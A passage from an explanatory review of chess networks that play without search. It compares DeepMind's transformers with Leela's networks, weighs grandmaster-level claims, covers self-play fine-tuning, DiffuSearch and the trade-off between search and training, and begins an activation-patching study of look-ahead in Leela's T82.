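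Ruoss and colleagues also trained a convolutional network of the AlphaZero type, which solved only 17.3 per cent of the puzzles. They had not tuned it and expected a specialised design to do much better. Leela's convolutional network did, solving 82.1 per cent with its policy alone, so the lower score is weak evidence of what convolutional networks can do in general.

### Which target works best?

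In the experiments with 1 million games, the action-value network solved 83.3 per cent of the puzzles, the state-value network 77.5 per cent and the best-move network 65.7 per cent. This comparison is unfair to the other two because the action-value network had about 30 times as much training data. It trained on the 1.6 billion legal moves in those games, while the others trained on the roughly 55 million positions.

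Ruoss and colleagues therefore retrained all three networks on exactly 40 million examples each and had them play one another. They set the best-move player's rating to zero in each column of the table.

| Target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | +492 ± 31 | +252 ± 22 |
| State value | +257 ± 23 | +264 ± 22 |
| Best move | 0 ± 28 | 0 ± 24 |

The action-value network's 235-point lead over the state-value network disappears when both train on the same amount of data, so the lead came from having more data rather than from what the network learned to predict. Action values are still the practical choice for anyone with a fixed collection of games and plenty of computing time, because each position yields about 29 training examples instead of one.

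The control also bears on why Leela's and AlphaZero's value players beat their policy players. One possible reason was that a value player evaluates the position after the move has been made. A state-value player does this too, whereas an action-value network has to work out the move's effect from its name. The two were equally strong, so at this size, evaluating the position after the move seems to help very little. Both run the network separately for every legal move.

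The best-move network remained about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because its training data contain less information, since a best-move label omits Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves. They suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but did not test this. Leela's policies are trained on such a distribution, the visit counts, and in the later version's tournament T82's policy was within 10 points of the 270-million-parameter network. That result fits the explanation, but Leela's network differs in too many other ways for the comparison to test it. The best-move player also runs its network only once per turn, which may explain part of the gap.

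The best-move target did not come last in every experiment. Ye and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 games, and their best-move network reached a rating of 1467 while their state-value network reached 1078, although both learned from the same 6.6 million positions. The action-value network was again the strongest, at 1521, and had 193 million examples. More examples seem to help, but the order of the other two targets may depend on the amount of data and the details of training.

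### Could the networks have memorised the answers?

A network that had only memorised Stockfish's evaluations would do badly on positions outside its training data. Ruoss and colleagues checked how many test positions also appear in the training data. In the 1,000 test games, which come from a different month, 14.7 per cent of positions do, mostly because players repeat popular openings. For the 10,000 puzzles, the overlap is 1.33 per cent, so they argue that memorisation can't explain the puzzle results.

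This is a convincing argument that the network does not rely on looking up exact positions. Even if the largest network had solved all 133 overlapping puzzles from memory, it would still have solved 93.4 per cent of the others. The overlap is larger for the test games, but even if the network had matched Stockfish's top move in every repeated position, it would still have matched it in 64 per cent of the new ones. The training curves support the same conclusion, since none of the three main networks got worse on new positions during training.

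The overlap figures may be somewhat too low. The text description of a position includes counters for the number of moves played and for the moves since the last capture or pawn move. If the check compared complete descriptions, it would have treated the same arrangement of pieces with a different counter as new. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, used a different set of 10 million Lichess games and found that 22.5 per cent of positions in held-out games matched a training position once they ignored the counters. Their data differ from ChessBench in how they filter games and count repeated positions, so the figure does not apply directly to ChessBench. The puzzle check also covers only each puzzle's starting position, not the later positions in its solution. Neither problem looks large enough to explain a score above 90 per cent.

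A more serious limitation is that the check counts only identical positions. The training data may contain thousands of positions that differ from a puzzle only in a small detail, such as a distant pawn on a3 instead of a2. None of them would count as overlap, yet a heuristic learned from them could solve the puzzle.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) draws this distinction by testing language models on three groups of positions. The first contains well-known positions that a model could have memorised outright. The second contains positions that only resemble known ones, and the paper describes success on these as associative recall, which combines memory and generalisation. The third contains positions with as little structural similarity to the training data as possible. Many Lichess puzzles probably belong in the second group,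 because they come from ordinary human games and often repeat standard tactical ideas.

The puzzle scores therefore show that the network isn't just a lookup table, but it may still rely on a large store of patterns that it applies to new positions. The 9-million-parameter network's rating fell by about 500 points in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, so at least some of its skill depends on seeing familiar kinds of positions.

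### DeepMind's networks and Leela's

In the first version of the paper, Ruoss and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the 270-million-parameter network was the strongest chess engine without explicit search. The only other chess networks in their comparison were AlphaZero's, from 2020. A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, pointed out that Leela had been using transformers for some time and that the paper didn't mention them. In the comments, one person doubted that the network was the strongest, and another said that a comparison with Leela's best networks was among the most important things missing.

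That same month, Leela's developers published *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which compared their networks with DeepMind's on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. They had each network evaluate every legal move, as Ruoss and colleagues had done, and took DeepMind's scores from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Leela's latest networks solved considerably more of the puzzles than the 270-million-parameter network, and BT4 did so even when it just played its policy's top move. AlphaZero's network scored about the same as T30, an old Leela network with the same architecture.

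This comparison has some weaknesses. The Leela Chess Zero developers were testing their own networks, and they measured only puzzle performance, which is an imperfect guide to playing strength. The two groups also used different samples of puzzles, and BT4 used an "optimistic" version of its policy output.

Monroe and Chalmers provided a more direct test in September 2024. They had their Chessformer networks play 1,000 games against the 270-million-parameter network and attempt the same 10,000 puzzles. The table shows their results alongside those from the first version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper.

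| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 6 million parameters, policy | 2105 ± 28 | 65.3% | 0.2 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million, action value | 2007 ± 15 | 85.5% | 14.2 billion |
| Chessformer, 243 million, policy | 2347 ± 10 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| Chessformer, 243 million, value | 2385 ± 10 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million, action value | 2299 ± 14 | 93.5% | 427 billion |

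The large Chessformer's policy solved as many puzzles as the 270-million-parameter network and was rated 48 points higher, using about a thirtieth of the computation. A higher puzzle score does not always mean a higher rating. Of the two small networks, the 6-million-parameter policy solved 20 percentage points fewer puzzles than the 9-million-parameter network but was rated almost 100 points higher.

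The later version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper includes Leela's T82 network, whose value player rated 119 points above their own best network. In it, they acknowledge that Leela's networks are stronger without search, and add that they never aimed to build the strongest possible player. In Monroe and colleagues' 2026 tournament, BT4's value player rated 167 points above the DeepMind network, and should score about 72 points in 100 games against it. DeepMind's network is therefore no longer the strongest searchless chess network, and the Lc0 results suggest that it may not have been the strongest when it first appeared. Miłosz and colleagues, who used BT4 as the starting point for further training, describe BT4 as the strongest.

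Part of the difference may come from how the networks represent the board. Monroe and colleagues argue that DeepMind's network uses the kind of position encoding common in language models, which weakens attention between squares that are far apart in the text. This may be inaccurate, because the first version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper specifies learned position encodings, which have no such rule built in. But learned encodings also give the network no initial information about ranks, files or diagonals, so it has to learn these from the data.

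The training data differ even more. Monroe and Chalmers trained their large network on around 100 billion positions, from 500 million self-play games of about 200 positions each, while ChessBench has 530 million positions. Their network also takes the seven previous positions as input, and DeepMind's does not. No one has trained the same network on equal amounts of Stockfish's evaluations and Leela's games, so these results do not show which engine provides better training data.

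## Do these networks play at grandmaster level?

The grandmaster claim comes from the original title of Ruoss and colleagues' paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, and rests mainly on one rating. Their 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 over 174 blitz games against humans, in which each player had only a few minutes per game. It reached only 2299 over 228 games mostly against bots.

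A human becomes a grandmaster by reaching an official rating of 2500 and getting strong results in official tournaments. Both must come from classical chess, a slow format in which games can last for hours. The claim that these networks play at grandmaster level therefore depends on how a Lichess blitz rating compares with an official one, and on whether a network that does well at blitz would also do well in slow games.

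### Why the network did worse against bots

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the 596-point gap. Humans tend to resign when losing badly, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may be on different scales. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than humans do.

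There is good evidence that Lichess's bot and human ratings are on different scales. According to *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, Lichess's normal matchmaking never pairs humans with bots, so a human has to find a bot in a list and challenge it. At most ten of the 228 games behind the lower rating were against humans. With so few games between the two groups, little keeps their ratings aligned. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per move, reached only 2940 in 42 games, mostly against bots. According to the same post, Magnus Carlsen's peak Lichess rating is nearly 3400, 500 points above his peak official rating of 2882. Stockfish is far stronger than Carlsen, so a rating of 2940 among bots must represent much better play than 2940 among humans.

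The network also makes tactical mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of national master level and above to analyse its games, and they traced most of its losses against bots to one blunder per game. In one game, the network's bishop captured a pawn on h3. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the white queen to attack it. White took the bishop on the next move. A search four plies deep would have shown that the capture lost the bishop.

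Such mistakes do less harm against weaker opponents. In another game, the network gave up a rook for a knight because it rated its position as better. One move later its evaluation had reversed and matched Stockfish's, but it still won. The masters describe an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices and a preference for moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when those moves are not the best. This style should work better against a human with little time than against a program that calculates well.

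There is less evidence on resignations. One of the published games ends on move 19 with the network a knight ahead and most of the pieces still on the board, so at least one opponent resigned early. Ruoss and colleagues do not report how often bots escaped from lost positions. They also did not rate any other program separately against humans, which would have helped show how much of the gap comes from the different scales.

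### Playing from a single position

The network reads a description of the current position, which contains almost nothing about the moves that led to it. This causes two problems.

A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The network cannot detect when this is about to happen, so it may draw a winning position by repeating moves. To reduce this risk, the program checks whether the network's next move would complete a repetition and, if it would, sets that move's value to 50 per cent. If the network rated a repeating move at 90 per cent and another move at 80, the program would play the other move. If every other move were losing, it would repeat the position and take the draw. The check covers only the next move, so the network can still play a move that leads to a forced repetition.

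The other problem is that the network can play aimlessly in winning positions, because it learned the same score for every forced checkmate. In a game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check on h6. Instead it gave check on d6, which forces mate in five. Either plan would win, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may switch to a different plan each turn. In a long game, this can lead to a draw or even a loss.

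As a workaround, when the network rates all of its top five moves above 99 per cent, the program uses Stockfish to confirm the assessment and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. Ruoss and colleagues write that their players use no explicit search at test time, but in these positions the player depends on Stockfish's search.

This is a narrow exception, because Stockfish takes over only when the network is already winning easily. It can still turn likely wins into certain ones, and Ruoss and colleagues do not report how often it took over or what the network's rating would have been without it. Stockfish probably helped more against bots, which play on in lost positions, than against humans, who often resign, so it probably added little to the rating of 2895, which came from games against humans. It is fair to call the network "searchless" while the result is in doubt,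 but Stockfish finishes some of its games.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg criticised the design on similar grounds and argued that the repetition rule would be very hard for a network to learn from examples. According to the post on DeepMind's claim, which mentions his criticism, these problems are minor because a player could reach grandmaster strength without knowing the rule, especially if opponents do not exploit this weakness.

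### How strong were the human opponents?

That post was more sceptical about the rating itself. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, at a guess by 200 to 300 points for most players and possibly more at the top. Subtracting that from 2895 gives about 2600 to 2700, but the post suggests that even 2900 on Lichess might only just correspond to grandmaster level. It also questions whether the people who challenge an unknown bot are typical players.

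A co-author of DeepMind's paper replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans. The sceptic accepted this and added an update saying the bot was as good as described.

The record of 365 games is weak evidence of how the network would do against grandmasters, because it clearly outclassed most of the people it played. If the network won every game it didn't lose, it scored 99.5 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 900 points under the Elo formula. A player rated 2895 could achieve this against opponents who average about 2000. Any draws, which the reply does not mention, would imply stronger opponents, but the games would still have been one-sided. The DeepMind author also said that many accounts rated around 1500 belonged to much stronger players. If so, the network's rating may be slightly too low,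 because a win against an underrated opponent earns too few points.

The 6–0 result is better evidence. If the two players were equally strong and draws were impossible, the network would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games. But the DeepMind author also wrote that the network had played several grandmasters and "beaten some", so this may have been its best result. None of these matches appears in the paper. The reasons given for leaving them out were legal issues, the large number of games needed for a reliable result, and grandmasters' reluctance to lose in public.

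In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, the grandmaster Sadler (2024) judged from the seven published games that the human opponents were "not that strong". He had once heard that a player of his own official strength, between 2600 and 2700, should have a Lichess blitz rating of about 3000, so he estimated that the network's 2895 corresponds to an official rating of around 2500. A regular Lichess player who commented on the sceptical post wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800, which would place 2895 above most of them. These conversions are informal, but they put the network close to grandmaster strength or above it, at least in blitz.

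Sadler had also played a 101-game match against Leela with its search limited to one position, and scored 78 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 220 Elo points. If his strength was 2600 to 2700, Leela's was about 2380 to 2480, slightly below his estimate of 2450 to 2550. Sadler often trained against this version of Leela and knew that it could blunder, so he may have scored better than another grandmaster would. He also expected a match against a newer network to be much closer. He guessed from the style of DeepMind's network that it was about as strong as the Leela he had played.

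### Leela's ratings on Lichess

Published ratings for Leela's policy range from 2099 to over 2600, partly because researchers tested different networks in different ways.

| Source | Network | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | LazyBot, slightly smaller than T82 | Over 2600 | Lichess blitz and rapid |
| Ruoss and colleagues | T82 | 2224 | Lichess, 37 games, mostly against bots |
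| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* | T82 | 2306 (bullet), 2099 (blitz), 2237 (rapid) | Lichess, with random choices in the first five moves |
| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* | T82 | 2268 | Tournament against weaker versions of itself and one fixed opponent |

The highest rating belongs to LazyBot, the policy-only bot mentioned earlier, not to T82. Jenner and colleagues took it from LazyBot's Lichess profile. They expected T82 to be somewhat stronger because it is larger, but T82's Lichess ratings are about 300 to 500 points lower. They do not say whom LazyBot played. If many of its opponents were human, the difference may have the same cause as the gap between the DeepMind network's two ratings.

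The lower ratings probably understate T82's strength. To add variety, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* sampled the network's first five moves in each Lichess game from the policy's probabilities. When the network chose every move this way in a separate tournament test, its rating fell from 2268 to 1367. Sampling only five moves would weaken its play much less, but could still leave it in a worse position. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the first five moves, but with a setting that favors the top choice much more strongly.

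Bullet is faster than blitz, and rapid is slower. A network that makes one pass per move does not benefit from extra time, so it chooses moves the same way at all three speeds. The 207-point difference between its bullet and blitz ratings must therefore come from its opponents or from chance, so any single Lichess rating is only a rough measure of its strength.

None of these figures supports the claim that T82 has official grandmaster strength. In a forum post about their study, Jenner and colleagues put Leela's policy at "maybe around 2400" on the official scale. That is a guess, but it is within the range that Sadler's match implies.

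### BT4 and slow chess

BT4, the strongest of the released searchless networks, has played very few reported games against humans. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, report that its policy won all five games against one of their own players, rated above 2100. This result is consistent with grandmaster strength, but also with considerably weaker play. By the Elo formula, ignoring draws, a player rated 2500 would win all five games against a 2100-rated opponent about 62 per cent of the time, and a player rated 2300 about 25 per cent.

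BT4 also has lapses that would be very unusual for a grandmaster. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it failed 0.4 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles. Its results against other programs are better evidence of its strength. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, its value player rated well above DeepMind's network. If DeepMind's network plays blitz at grandmaster strength, BT4 probably does too.

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues argued that the grandmaster label "outruns the evidence". They point out that online ratings run well above official ones, and that no one has tested any of these networks in classical games. The only results against humans they found were from Lichess blitz and BT4's five games. They do not mention Sadler's match, which was longer and against a much stronger player. However, that match involved an older network, and Sadler does not give the time limit.

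The lack of classical games matters because extra time helps only the human. A grandmaster with several minutes for a move can check a sacrifice for flaws or spot a reply like the pawn push to g4, while the network's play stays the same. Opponents could also prepare for the network, since it nearly always chooses the same move in the same position, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that people who play it repeatedly may find weaknesses for this reason. So the networks would probably do worse against grandmasters in classical games than in blitz, though no one has measured by how much.

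Ruoss and colleagues now say that the claim of grandmaster-level play "currently holds only against human opponents". They mainly wanted to find out whether a network could approximate Stockfish's search, and the network's 400-point deficit against Stockfish matters more for that question than its rank among humans. The available results make grandmaster strength plausible in blitz, but they do not establish it in the slow games in which players earn the title.

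## Can more training make up for the missing search?

BT4, Leela's strongest released network, learned to imitate a search by predicting its visit counts. According to Miłosz and colleagues, this is poor preparation for playing without search. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move, and BT4's training games came from players that searched. Without search, BT4 makes mistakes that those players would have avoided, and the mistakes lead to positions that were rare in its training data. Its next moves are then less reliable, so errors can build up. Further training without search has so far made BT4 better at tactics but hardly any stronger as a player.

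### Training by playing without search

Miłosz and colleagues had BT4 play 1,024 games against itself at a time, drawing each move at random from the policy's probabilities. After each move, the program compares the value output before and after it. If v is the expected score for the player to move (the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw), the advantage of a move a that leads from position s to position s′ is

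A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Since v(s′) is the opponent's expected score, 1 − v(s′) is the player's own. If the player's expected score is 0.55 before a move and the opponent's is 0.35 after it, the move's advantage is 0.65 − 0.55, or 0.10. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The run took 2,000 steps and about two million moves.

This kind of training can narrow a policy too far. Once a move's probability is close to zero, the program almost never tries it, so no result can make it more likely again. The usual remedy, an entropy bonus, rewards the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including obvious blunders. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalise the new policy π for dropping moves to which the original policy π₀ gave a substantial probability. The policy's loss for one move is

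−A(s, a) log π(a | s) + β Σ π₀(b | s) log [π₀(b | s) / π(b | s)]

where the sum covers every legal move b, and β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.01. The sum is called the forward KL divergence.

In the invented position from earlier, the original policy gave 0.6 to the pawn capture, 0.2 to the king move and 0.2 to a third move. If training raised the capture to 0.98 and cut the other two to 0.01 each, the sum would be 0.90. If it cut them to 0.0001 each, the sum would be 2.73, and it would keep growing as those probabilities approached zero. The reverse KL divergence, which is common in language-model training, swaps π and π₀. Between the same two cases, it would rise only from 0.42 to 0.51 and then level off, so training could nearly eliminate the king move with little added penalty, even though it is the best move.

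The program also plays less randomly when the value output gives one result a high probability. In one endgame with a single mating move, BT4's policy gave the mate 69 per cent and a harmless check 27 per cent. With this adjustment, the program always plays the mate.

These are the results with that adjustment, along with a control trained only on puzzles:

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Puzzles rated 2400 or more | Mates in four | Change in rating |
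|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BT4) | 93.9% | 60.0% | 77.2% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | 60.5% | 79.2% | +10 ± 8 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | 81.6% | −6 ± 8 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | 94.8% | 62.7% | 81.3% | +16 ± 8 |
| Self-play, forward KL | 94.9% | 62.7% | 81.4% | +12 ± 8 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | — | −258 ± 9 |

The tactical gains are clear, but the gains in strength are tiny compared with the 566 points that 400 simulations added to Leela's T82 network. The new network trained with the forward penalty scored about 52 per cent against BT4. Miłosz and colleagues trained each version only once and chose each penalty's weight by its puzzle score, so the order of the top few versions means little. Self-play with no penalty added almost as much strength, but it made the network's play extremely narrow. From the starting position, that network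 gave 99.9 per cent of its probability to one four-ply line. The network trained with the forward penalty spread 95 per cent of its probability over about 1,400 lines, and the original BT4 spread the same share over about 22,000.

The source of the training signal helps explain the small gain. The advantage compares evaluations one ply apart, so the policy mostly learns what the value output can already detect after a move is played. In one puzzle, the value output gave a queen sacrifice a 100 per cent expected score and every alternative 62 per cent or less, but the policy ranked the sacrifice third. BT4's value player, which makes this comparison for every legal move, rated 92 points above its policy player in Monroe and colleagues' tournament. This gap roughly indicates how much this kind of training might add, but it is not a strict limit because the value output also learns during self-play.

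### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

For the control, Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 for the same 2,000 steps on the solutions to Lichess puzzles, leaving out the puzzles used for testing. The resulting network made by far the largest tactical gains, but it won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original BT4, drew 101 and lost 730.

They attribute the loss to the training positions. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game have no single move that is much better than the rest. A network trained only on puzzles isn't trained to choose between several reasonable moves, and it may learn to play as if there were a winning combination when there isn't one.

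Another of their networks, trained with a very strong entropy bonus, solved 83 per cent of the 10,000 puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' test but lost 933 of 1,000 games to BT4 and was rated 576 points below it. The policy of Leela's convolutional network solved about the same share of the puzzles but was rated only 278 points below BT4's. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor way to compare the playing strength of networks trained by different methods.

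### Which mistakes the training corrected

The version with the forward penalty solved 1,405 puzzles that BT4 had failed and failed 383 that BT4 had solved. Miłosz and colleagues also found 6,840 individual positions within the puzzles where BT4 chose a wrong move, and the new network corrected 1,595 of them. Its success depended heavily on how much probability BT4 had given to the right move.

| BT4's probability for the right move | Positions BT4 got wrong | Share corrected |
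|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 390 | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 0.30 | 2,208 | about 41% |

In 71 per cent of BT4's mistakes, the right move was its second choice. The training corrected 29 per cent of these mistakes, but none of the 186 in which the right move ranked sixth or lower. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to self-play, which can only reinforce moves it tries. The network was not trained on the puzzle positions, though, so this explanation applies only indirectly. Even a small, general change to the network would reverse close decisions first, but the changes were often large. Where the new network corrected a mistake, the right move gained an average of 36 percentage points.

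A search that runs long enough can find moves to which the policy gives almost no probability. Two thousand steps of self-play did not find such moves. Longer training might, but the forward penalty only protects moves to which BT4 already gave substantial probability and does not raise the probability of the others.

### Predicting future positions

Another approach is to train a network to predict how the game will continue. Ye and colleagues did this with DiffuSearch, a transformer with 7 million parameters. For each training position, it learns to predict Stockfish's best move, the resulting position, the best reply, and so on through the fourth move.

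DiffuSearch uses discrete diffusion. During training, the program blanks out random parts of the sequence and the network learns to restore them. During play, everything after the current position starts blank. The network fills in the whole sequence, the program keeps the parts with the highest probability and blanks the rest, and the process repeats for 20 rounds. Predictions about later moves can therefore change the first move. DiffuSearch doesn't build a search tree, but it uses far more computation than a single forward pass.

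After training on the same 100,000 games, DiffuSearch rated 1995 and solved 58.5 per cent of the puzzles, while an ordinary policy network rated 1467 and solved 20.8 per cent. DiffuSearch also beat a version of the policy network with 100 rounds of MCTS, but it has not beaten a search that works well. The MCTS raised that network's rating by only two points, probably because the value network guiding it was a weak player. In Braun's tests, 100 rounds added 798 points.

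Ye and colleagues also varied what the network had to predict, using 10,000 games. They measured how often its first move matched Stockfish's.

| Training target | Match with Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Best move only | 22.1% |
| Four moves, without the positions | 15.1% |
| Best move, then random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Best move, then random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
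| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Training on Stockfish's full line instead of the best move alone improved the match by 19.2 percentage points, but 17.4 of those points remained when the later moves were random. A network trained on random continuations cannot have learned from them which replies are good. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how moves change the board, and only a little from foreseeing the best line.

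It isn't clear whether the method would still help with much more data. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network, trained on 100 times as many games, solved 85.5 per cent of the same puzzles by predicting the value of each move.

### Moving towards winning positions

*Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on 5 million ChessBench positions to turn each position into a vector. Training pulls two vectors together if Stockfish's win percentages for the positions are within five points of each other, and pushes them apart otherwise. Positions winning for White and positions winning for Black end up in different regions of the space. Subtracting Black's average vector from White's gives an "advantage" direction, and the program scores a position by how closely its vector points in that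 direction.

To choose a move, the program scores every legal move, keeps the best three, scores the replies to each, and continues to a fixed depth. This is a narrow tree search, so the program is not searchless. Its rating rose from 2115 at a depth of two plies to 2593 at six, a 478-point gain that shows how much it depends on search. The ratings come from games against Stockfish set to limited strengths, so they are not comparable with the figures for BT4.

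A follow-up by Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), tested the program, now called SOLIS, against Stockfish at equal depth. At five plies, the larger version scored 110 points out of 200. SOLIS searches at most 364 positions at this depth by the paper's count, while Stockfish averaged 338, so the figures don't support the paper's argument that SOLIS searches far fewer. The count also covers only the positions SOLIS keeps. It has to score every legal move to find the best three, which at 30 moves per position means up to about 3,600 evaluations. The results show that the vectors are good enough to guide a search, but not that they can replace one.

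### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes, then tested the 9×9 networks with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training compute, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, down to a search of a single position.

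At that rate, replacing a search of 400 positions would take about 160 times as much training compute. This could be worthwhile for a program that plays many games, since it is trained once but would have to search at every move. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to improve one decision while training has to improve the network across all positions.

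The rate may not carry over to chess. Jones's best networks played 9×9 Hex about as well as a program that plays it perfectly, and no chess network is close to that. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but those games are also simple.

Braun's chess experiments are newer and compare search with network size. Braun trained a small network, with about 470,000 parameters, to imitate the main one, which has 13 times as many. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 rounds of search, and the large one reached 2,925 with 1,000 rounds. The margins of error overlap, so a hundred times as much search at best made up for the smaller size. Search also brought diminishing returns. Increasing it from 100 rounds to 1,000 added 469 points to the large network's rating, the next tenfold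 increase added 189, and the one after that added 137. Braun expected further training of the same network to add only tens of points.

A rate close to Jones's has since appeared in language models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two levels of training compute on a set of difficult science questions. The model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300). This is a single comparison on a different kind of task, so the match with Jones's 15 may be a coincidence.

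### The mistakes that search removes

Chess endgames with very few pieces make it possible to count a network's mistakes exactly, because tablebases list the result of every position with perfect play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested two versions of a Leela network, one from very early in its training and one from much later. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. These are the totals for six endgames with four pieces, covering 20.6 million positions:

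| Network | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Late in training | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

In these endgames, the later network made fewer mistakes without search than the early one made with a small search. Search still removed 98.5 per cent of the mistakes that remained after training.

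Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by depth, which for a won position is the number of plies to checkmate with best play. In endgames with a queen against a rook, the later network's policy made mistakes even when the win was short. With a search of 400 simulations, the network made mistakes only in some of the deeper positions. The policy's error rate was highest at depths with few positions. This suggests that its errors have more to do with unfamiliar positions than with long wins, although the number of positions in a tablebase is only a rough guide to how often similar ones occurred in training.

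Search corrects the policy most easily when the value output is accurate. In one position, the policy ranked moving the queen to a1, which only draws, slightly above moving it to g1, which wins. The value output was clearly higher for the winning move, and search switched to it after a few simulations. In another position, the policy correctly ranked a pawn move to d4 first, but the value output was higher for a king move that only draws. Search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move only at about 2,700.

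## Does a chess network represent moves it has not yet played?

Ratings and puzzle scores cannot show whether a network looks ahead, so Jenner and colleagues examined the internals of T82, the 15-layer Leela transformer. They wanted to know whether T82 represents the third ply of a line and whether it uses that to choose the first.

Their example is the puzzle described earlier, in which White plays knight to g6, Black takes the knight with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving the rook from d4 to h4.

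T82 could store information about the rook move anywhere, but its policy output reads each move from that move's starting and target squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on their starting and target squares, which makes h4 the most interesting square in the example.

T82 normally receives earlier positions along with the current one, so every altered position would have needed an invented history. They therefore first trained the network a little further to work from the current position alone. The new version was as strong as the original on their puzzles and in games between the two.

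### Choosing puzzles that defeat a weak network

Many tactical puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. In a forum post about the project, Jenner recalls that early experiments on ordinary puzzles gave noisy results, often with small effects. The results became much clearer once the group removed every puzzle that a weaker network could solve.

The weaker network was Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, compared with T82's 109 million. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles at least three plies long and kept those that met three conditions:

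- The weak network gives each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent.
- T82 gives each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent.
- The weak network gives the opponent's first reply a probability of at least 50 per cent.

The first condition removes the easy puzzles. It applies to every move the player has to find, so in the example the weak network must miss the rook's checkmate as well as the knight sacrifice. The second lets the researchers know which line to look for, because if T82 failed a puzzle, it might be representing any of many wrong lines. The third keeps puzzles in which the reply is fairly obvious, because nobody could predict the third ply if it depended on an uncertain reply.

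About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve their results. The selection still favours positions where look-ahead is most likely, but it doesn't guarantee look-ahead, because a network with 280 times as many parameters could also have learned much better heuristics.

The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. In the example, both the knight and the pawn land on g6.

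### Changing one detail of the position

The next step was to compare how T82 processes each puzzle with how it processes a slightly altered version in which the winning move no longer works. The alteration has to be small because if the positions differed in many ways, most of the network's activations would differ too, and the comparison would provide little evidence about look-ahead.

For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. It discards the illegal ones and applies three filters:

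1. T82's probability for the original winning move must fall below 10 per cent.
2. The weak network's rating of that move must hardly fall (by no more than 0.2 in log odds, a measure explained below).
3. The position must not become much better for the player, according to T82's value output. Otherwise, T82 might abandon the original move only because the alteration had created an easier win, such as a queen left undefended.

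From the remaining positions, the program picks the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities the least.

In the example, the alteration is on h6, which is on the same file as h4, so a piece there presumably blocks the rook's checkmate and leaves White a knight down with no compensation. The weak network already gave the knight move little probability, so its output barely changes. The filters therefore select details that matter to T82 but not to the weak network, and the experiments are a search for whatever makes T82 better at these puzzles, which could be look-ahead, though the method does not assume it.

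### Activation patching

For the vector on h4 after layer 10, activation patching works like this:

1. T82 processes the altered position, and the program saves the vector on every square after every layer.
2. T82 processes the original position up to the end of layer 10.
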